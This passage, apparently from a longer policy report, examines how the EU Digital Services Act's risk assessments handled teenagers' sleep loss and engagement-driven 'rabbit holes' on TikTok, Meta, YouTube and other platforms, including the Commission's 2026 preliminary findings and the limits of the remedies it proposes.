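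Lost sleep is probably one of those harms. All three proposals concern the most advanced models and the dangers that might justify an emergency order or a refused release. A recommender system that keeps teenagers awake is unlikely to be such a model or pose such a danger, so the video company could choose the more profitable objective under any of the three proposals.

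## Europe's risk assessments of recommender systems

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the biggest online services to assess every year what harm they may do, and to reduce the risks they find. This makes it harder for a large video platform in Europe to ignore teenagers' sleep. Many of these services tune their recommender systems largely for engagement, so the law is the closest test so far of whether a compulsory assessment can reveal what an objective leaves out.

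### What the DSA requires

These duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. They are starting to cover chatbots too. The European Commission, which enforces them, has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

Article 34 lists the risks a company must assess, which Sullivan (2025), in *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, groups into four areas:

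- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate and elections
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

Lost sleep belongs in the fourth area. A platform has to consider every area on the list, whereas a highway agency could drop an effect during scoping. The platform must also examine whether and how the design of its recommender system influences each risk (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). If it didn't have this second duty, it could discuss the videos that users upload without examining why its system recommended them.

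Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Suppose the video company in the earlier example has a turnover of $5 billion. The maximum fine would be $300 million, which is 30 times the extra $10 million a year it could earn from the objective that makes teenagers lose more sleep. Even a 5% chance of that fine each year would mean an expected loss of $15 million a year, which is more than the extra income.

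A company must also assess the risks before it introduces a feature "likely to have a critical impact" on them. Meta did so in early 2025, before replacing fact-checkers with notes written by users. Switching a recommender's objective from viewers' ratings to watch time could well qualify, so the DSA comes closer than the AI laws described earlier to requiring an assessment when a company chooses an objective. The company first decides what counts as critical, but the Commission can disagree. In 2024 it opened a case against TikTok for failing to assess the risks before launching a scheme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU.

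An independent auditor checks each company's compliance every year. Auditors normally work from criteria that someone else has set, but the Commission set none for risk assessments. Sullivan reports that the company often wrote its own interpretation of what the law required, which the auditor accepted and then tested the company against. Most auditors declined to give an opinion on assessments that the Commission was already investigating.

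The public sees an assessment only after the audit, up to three months after the company receives the auditor's report. Google's first published assessment dated from August 2023 and came out about 15 months later. Companies may also remove sensitive information. X, formerly Twitter, blacked out a whole table on how often it acted against posts in each EU language, although the Commission had questioned whether X gave language enough attention. Under private pressure from the Commission, some companies published their 2024 assessments a year earlier than the law required.

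### What the first reports contained

In November 2024, 19 services began publishing their first reports, which ran to thousands of pages. In *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed the reports as a step towards accountability but found that they largely neglected the role of design and lacked specific data, measures and methods. It concluded that the first round gave outsiders no new information about the risks or how well the remedies worked.

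The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign groups, came to a similar conclusion about Google, Meta, TikTok and X in its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025). The table combines the two reviews' findings on well-being.

| Service | What the company wrote about | What the reviewers found missing |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The risk of behavioural addiction in children, with break reminders, bedtime reminders and limits on autoplay | Evidence that these measures work |
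| Facebook and Instagram | Well-being as a theme running through other risks | How Meta's own features could encourage harmful use |
| Snapchat | Seven pages on well-being, mostly about harmful content | The effects of disappearing posts, the map feature and a tool that recommends adults to minors |
| TikTok | A tool for limiting daily screen time | Whether the tool reduces use, and how the design encourages it |
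| X | The risk that heavy use leads to depression or self-harm | Any measure against heavy use |

X's entry shows how a company can identify the right harm without addressing it. After describing the dangers of heavy use, X cited its ban on posts that promote suicide or self-harm. That ban may protect people from some posts, but it would not reduce the time they spend on X.

Meta explained that it treated mental and physical health as relevant to every other risk. The coalition found that, as a result, Meta's assessments barely covered overuse of its services. Facebook's 95-page report contained the term "problematic use" once, as background to a remedy. TikTok also narrowed its assessment, writing that its service was neither aimed specifically at minors nor used mainly by them, although a service with mostly adult users can still harm millions of teenagers.

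Documents released in American lawsuits indicate that TikTok's own staff expected time-management tools to do little about harmful use by minors. If so, TikTok presented these tools as a remedy in its first assessment even though its own experts had little faith in them, and readers could not have learned of those doubts from the assessment alone.

Both reviews cover only the published versions, and the Commission may have received better evidence in private. However, an outside experiment suggests that companies could have published more about design without revealing secrets. Researchers simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders on YouTube for the first time. Nearly three in four of the videos YouTube then suggested were about eating disorders or weight loss, and one in three contained harmful material about eating disorders. One simulated teenager cannot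 show how often this happens to real ones, but YouTube could have run the same test on thousands of simulated accounts and published the average.

### Useful disclosures and defensive writing

A few passages did reveal something about the systems' objectives. Meta wrote that it limits the influence of shares and comments when its systems distribute posts on sensitive topics. This shows that Meta gives weight to them elsewhere and thinks that weight can be harmful. Google argued that ranking trustworthy material higher can be a more proportionate response to harmful content than deletion. TikTok, by contrast, wrote only that it serves content "based on interests and user engagement so entertainment is always personal", which does not explain what happens when users' interests and well-being conflict.

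Sullivan also praised most companies for beginning with a plain description of how their products work, which ordinary users rarely get to see, and LinkedIn for borrowing a model from environmental impact assessment. LinkedIn judged how severe a risk was by asking which systems it would affect, from politics to people's well-being.

Sullivan, who runs an industry body called the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, also offers the best defence of the reports' blandness. Companies wrote defensively, as American agencies do under NEPA, because they knew that other governments, campaigners and litigants would read the reports as well as the regulator. The Commission had also given them almost no guidance and never defined a "systemic" risk. Wikipedia left out what it regards as its biggest risk, governments blocking the whole site, because it did not consider this a systemic risk in the EU.

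Defensive writing cannot be the whole explanation, because YouTube discussed addiction in children even though Google's lawyers presumably worried about the same readers. Clearer guidance would also do little where a company knew about a harm but was afraid to write it down, because the company would mostly learn which headings to use.

### What changed in later rounds

By 2026 many platforms had completed three rounds of risk assessments. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law compares the reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X from 2023 to 2025. It finds some progress but five remaining gaps: vague descriptions of risks, too little attention to fundamental rights, irrelevant or missing data, unclear use of outside consultation, and neglect of differences between EU countries. Many reports exceeded 100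 pages but still lacked the detail needed to understand a platform's decisions. The review focuses on fundamental rights, so it is weaker evidence about sleep or mental health.

TikTok's reports allow a more direct comparison. In 2023, TikTok wrote that it diversified its feed so that younger users would not see repetitive content, and it discussed mental health risks only in connection with suicide challenges and hoaxes. Isola found that in its 2025 report, TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see and that recommender systems may contribute to longer use. TikTok also accepted that repeatedly watching similar videos, which it called "Concentrated Content", may harm people's well-being even if every video follows the rules.

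This is progress in naming the harm. Between the two reports, campaigners had criticised the first one and the Commission had opened an investigation, so the yearly assessment may not be the only cause. TikTok disclosed much less about the size of the harm. It put repeated exposure into a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with dangerous challenges, social comparison and other problems. It rated only the category as a whole, at "Medium-High" risk before TikTok's safeguards and "Medium" after them.

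A single rating for several risks can hide a rise or fall in any one of them. Suppose TikTok removed most videos of dangerous challenges while its feed became more repetitive. The risk from dangerous challenges would fall and the risk from repetition would rise, but the category could stay at "Medium". A reader could not tell from that rating whether teenagers who watched sad videos were better or worse off.

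The evidence behind the rating had a similar problem. TikTok's main safeguard, "dispersion", spaces out videos on themes that may become harmful when repeated. Isola points out that TikTok supported its rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules, but dispersion deals with videos that don't break them. The table compares the evidence TikTok gave with evidence that would have tested its claims.

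| Subject | Evidence TikTok gave | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | Removals of rule-breaking videos | How often users see several videos on one theme, with and without dispersion |
| Tools for users | How many people use them | How much the feed changes afterwards, and for how long |
| Risk to minors | One rating for a broad category | A separate rating for repeated exposure among users aged 13 to 17 |

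TikTok could apparently have produced the first kind of evidence. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes a confidential TikTok review reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. One case is not enough to establish what the changes would have prevented. But with a control group of that size, TikTok should have been able to measure fairly precisely how much the changes reduced repetition. The Knight-Georgetown Institute had recommended including the combined results of such experiments in risk assessments.

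### How engagement produces a rabbit hole

A "rabbit hole" is a feed that narrows around one subject as the system responds to what someone watches. This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose 5% of the videos in a teenager's feed are about dieting, and the teenager watches each of them twice as long as other videos, perhaps because they are upsetting. Each day, the system sets each subject's share of the feed to its share of the previous day's watch time.

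On the second day, about 10% of the feed is about dieting, and over the next four days the share rises to 17%, 30%, 46% and 63%. The teenager's taste has not changed during the week. The system has treated longer viewing as a request for more, and each day's feed has increased the time spent on dieting videos the next day.

Suppose the teenager taps a "not interested" button on the fourth day, which cuts the share from 30% to 17%. If the system still prioritises watch time, the share returns to 30% a day later. A cap on dieting videos would work better, provided the system classified "what I eat in a day" videos and weight-loss videos under the same theme.

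TikTok's real system is far more complicated, but the example shows why checking individual videos is not enough. Each video may be harmless, just as the bypass and the warehouse were each harmless to the herons. The harm comes from the sequence of videos, which the recommender system creates.

Watch time is also a poor guide to what people want. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) points out that even a "like" may mean that someone thinks a subject deserves attention, and that some people save a video to criticise it later. An engagement objective counts all of these as interest.

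### The Commission's findings in 2026

The Commission published three preliminary findings on these designs in 2026. A preliminary finding is closer to a formal charge than a verdict, because the company can still inspect the evidence and reply.

| Date | Service | What the Commission found neglected in the assessment | Examples of changes it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Minors' use at night and how often people open the app | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks and adapt the recommender system |
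| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Minors' use at night and how optimising formats such as reels could cause compulsive use | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender system less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok | How the recommender system may lead people into rabbit holes | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, improve user controls and test the algorithm regularly |

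In the first case, the European Commission objected to TikTok's recommender system and to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argued that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode" and weakens their self-control. It also said that TikTok's time-management tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents.

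The signals that the Commission says TikTok disregarded can reveal what total screen time would miss. If two 14-year-olds each watch for 90 minutes a day, one after school and the other from midnight to half past one, only the second is likely to be losing sleep. Likewise, someone who opens the app once for an hour may be enjoying a film review, while someone who opens it 60 times for a minute each may be struggling to stop. TikTok could measure both night-time use and how often people open the app without a new study, because an app's ordinary records include when people open it.

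TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The July case against Meta was similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded "available information" about minors' use at night. If that is right, Meta had relevant data but left them out of its analysis. The Commission also found that teenagers could easily dismiss the time limits Meta turns on for them by default.

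Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts Meta's maximum fine at about $12 billion, but the Commission may not win. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis of the finding contestable and the decision largely strategic and symbolic. The DSA requires effective measures against a risk but does not mention a ban on infinite scroll, so a court could decide that the Commission has asked for too much.

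The European Commission's November finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerned the system's objective. The Commission preliminarily found that the system gave viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something, and that dispersion did not sufficiently reduce repeated exposure to videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. The possible effects of this exposure included anxiety, lower self-esteem and worse eating disorders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

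Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender system of a major platform. They had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so TikTok could not answer by deleting more of them. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how its platform works, and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

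None of the three cases had produced a final decision by the November announcement. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok since the Commission opened its main investigation in February 2024. Only the advertising transparency case has ended, with binding commitments in December 2025. The Commission could order temporary measures if it saw a risk of serious harm to users. Meanwhile, TikTok can keep using viewing time as a signal, as it has for the 33 months since the investigation began.

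### What removing watch time would change

The Commission's proposed remedy is more specific than anything in the companies' own assessments, but it could fail in two ways.

TikTok could stop using viewing time as an input while still training its system to keep people watching. If people who like and share dieting videos also tend to watch them for longer, the system could learn to predict watch time from likes and shares. The feed would then narrow again, even though viewing time was no longer an input. An effective order would have to cover the quantity the system is trained to increase as well as the data it receives.

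Stated preferences can also differ from what is good for someone. A teenager with an eating disorder may sincerely choose "weight loss" from a list of interests. Relying on such choices would help people who want to leave a rabbit hole more than those who want to stay. TikTok would still need to limit repetition of sensitive subjects, and someone would have to decide which subjects those are.

A system can also use watch time legitimately, for example to learn that someone enjoys long cooking videos without asking them. The Commission wants regular tests, but its summary does not specify what TikTok would have to test. The tests could compare the current feed with one that ignores watch time and one that uses it but limits repetition. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie would prefer an independent audit with published results.

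### Whether the written assessments helped

Outsiders identified this harm before the public could read any DSA assessment. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that TikTok was flooding teenagers' feeds with videos about eating disorders. Amnesty International's research in 2023 found that children who engaged with mental health videos could end up being shown a stream of depressive and suicidal content. TikTok's first published assessment, in 2024, was less informative about the problem than either of these investigations.

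The Commission also drew the evidence for its case from sources other than the assessments. In February and July, it relied on internal data and documents, answers to its requests for information, scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. For the rabbit-hole case, officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. A regulator with the same powers and staff might have built much the same case even if TikTok had never written an assessment.

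Still, the written assessments gave the Commission three things it could use. The first was an admission by TikTok. Martin reports that, according to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but had not analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards. TikTok wrote that repeated exposure can harm people, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The assessments also contained claims that investigators could check. TikTok had presented dispersion as its main defence against repetition, so the Commission could look at the feeds to see whether the videos were dispersed. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Investigators can watch what a feed recommends to establish whether it becomes repetitive, though access to the weights would help explain why.

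Before the DSA, no rule required a company to assess its users' night-time viewing. Under Article 34, leaving such an obvious signal out of a risk assessment can itself be a breach. This is simpler for the Commission to argue than proving that an app caused a particular teenager's insomnia.

Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered, because the Commission's evidence is confidential and it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot learn to pass the tests. TikTok can examine the case file, but independent researchers cannot yet check whether the Commission or TikTok has described the feed correctly.

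Dittmer, a campaigner presenting Amnesty's research, argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026) that the arrangement favours the companies, because enforcement starts from the platforms' own reports and regulators must prove a breach without clear standards. Dittmer wants the EU to set binding design standards and make companies prove that they meet them. Sullivan agrees that the process needs guidance but warns that overly detailed rules could make the most expensive form of compliance the norm. Standards are easiest to defend for things a company already records, such as minors' use at night, and harder to write for loneliness or self-esteem, which a company cannot read from its logs.

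In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Selbst had hoped that assessments would inform policymakers even where they did not improve a company's design, and something like that seems to have happened here, though only after two and a half years of investigation. The word "solely" could weaken the provision, because a feed that gave 95% of its weight to watch time and 5% to children's stated preferences would not rely solely on engagement but could keep them awake just as long.
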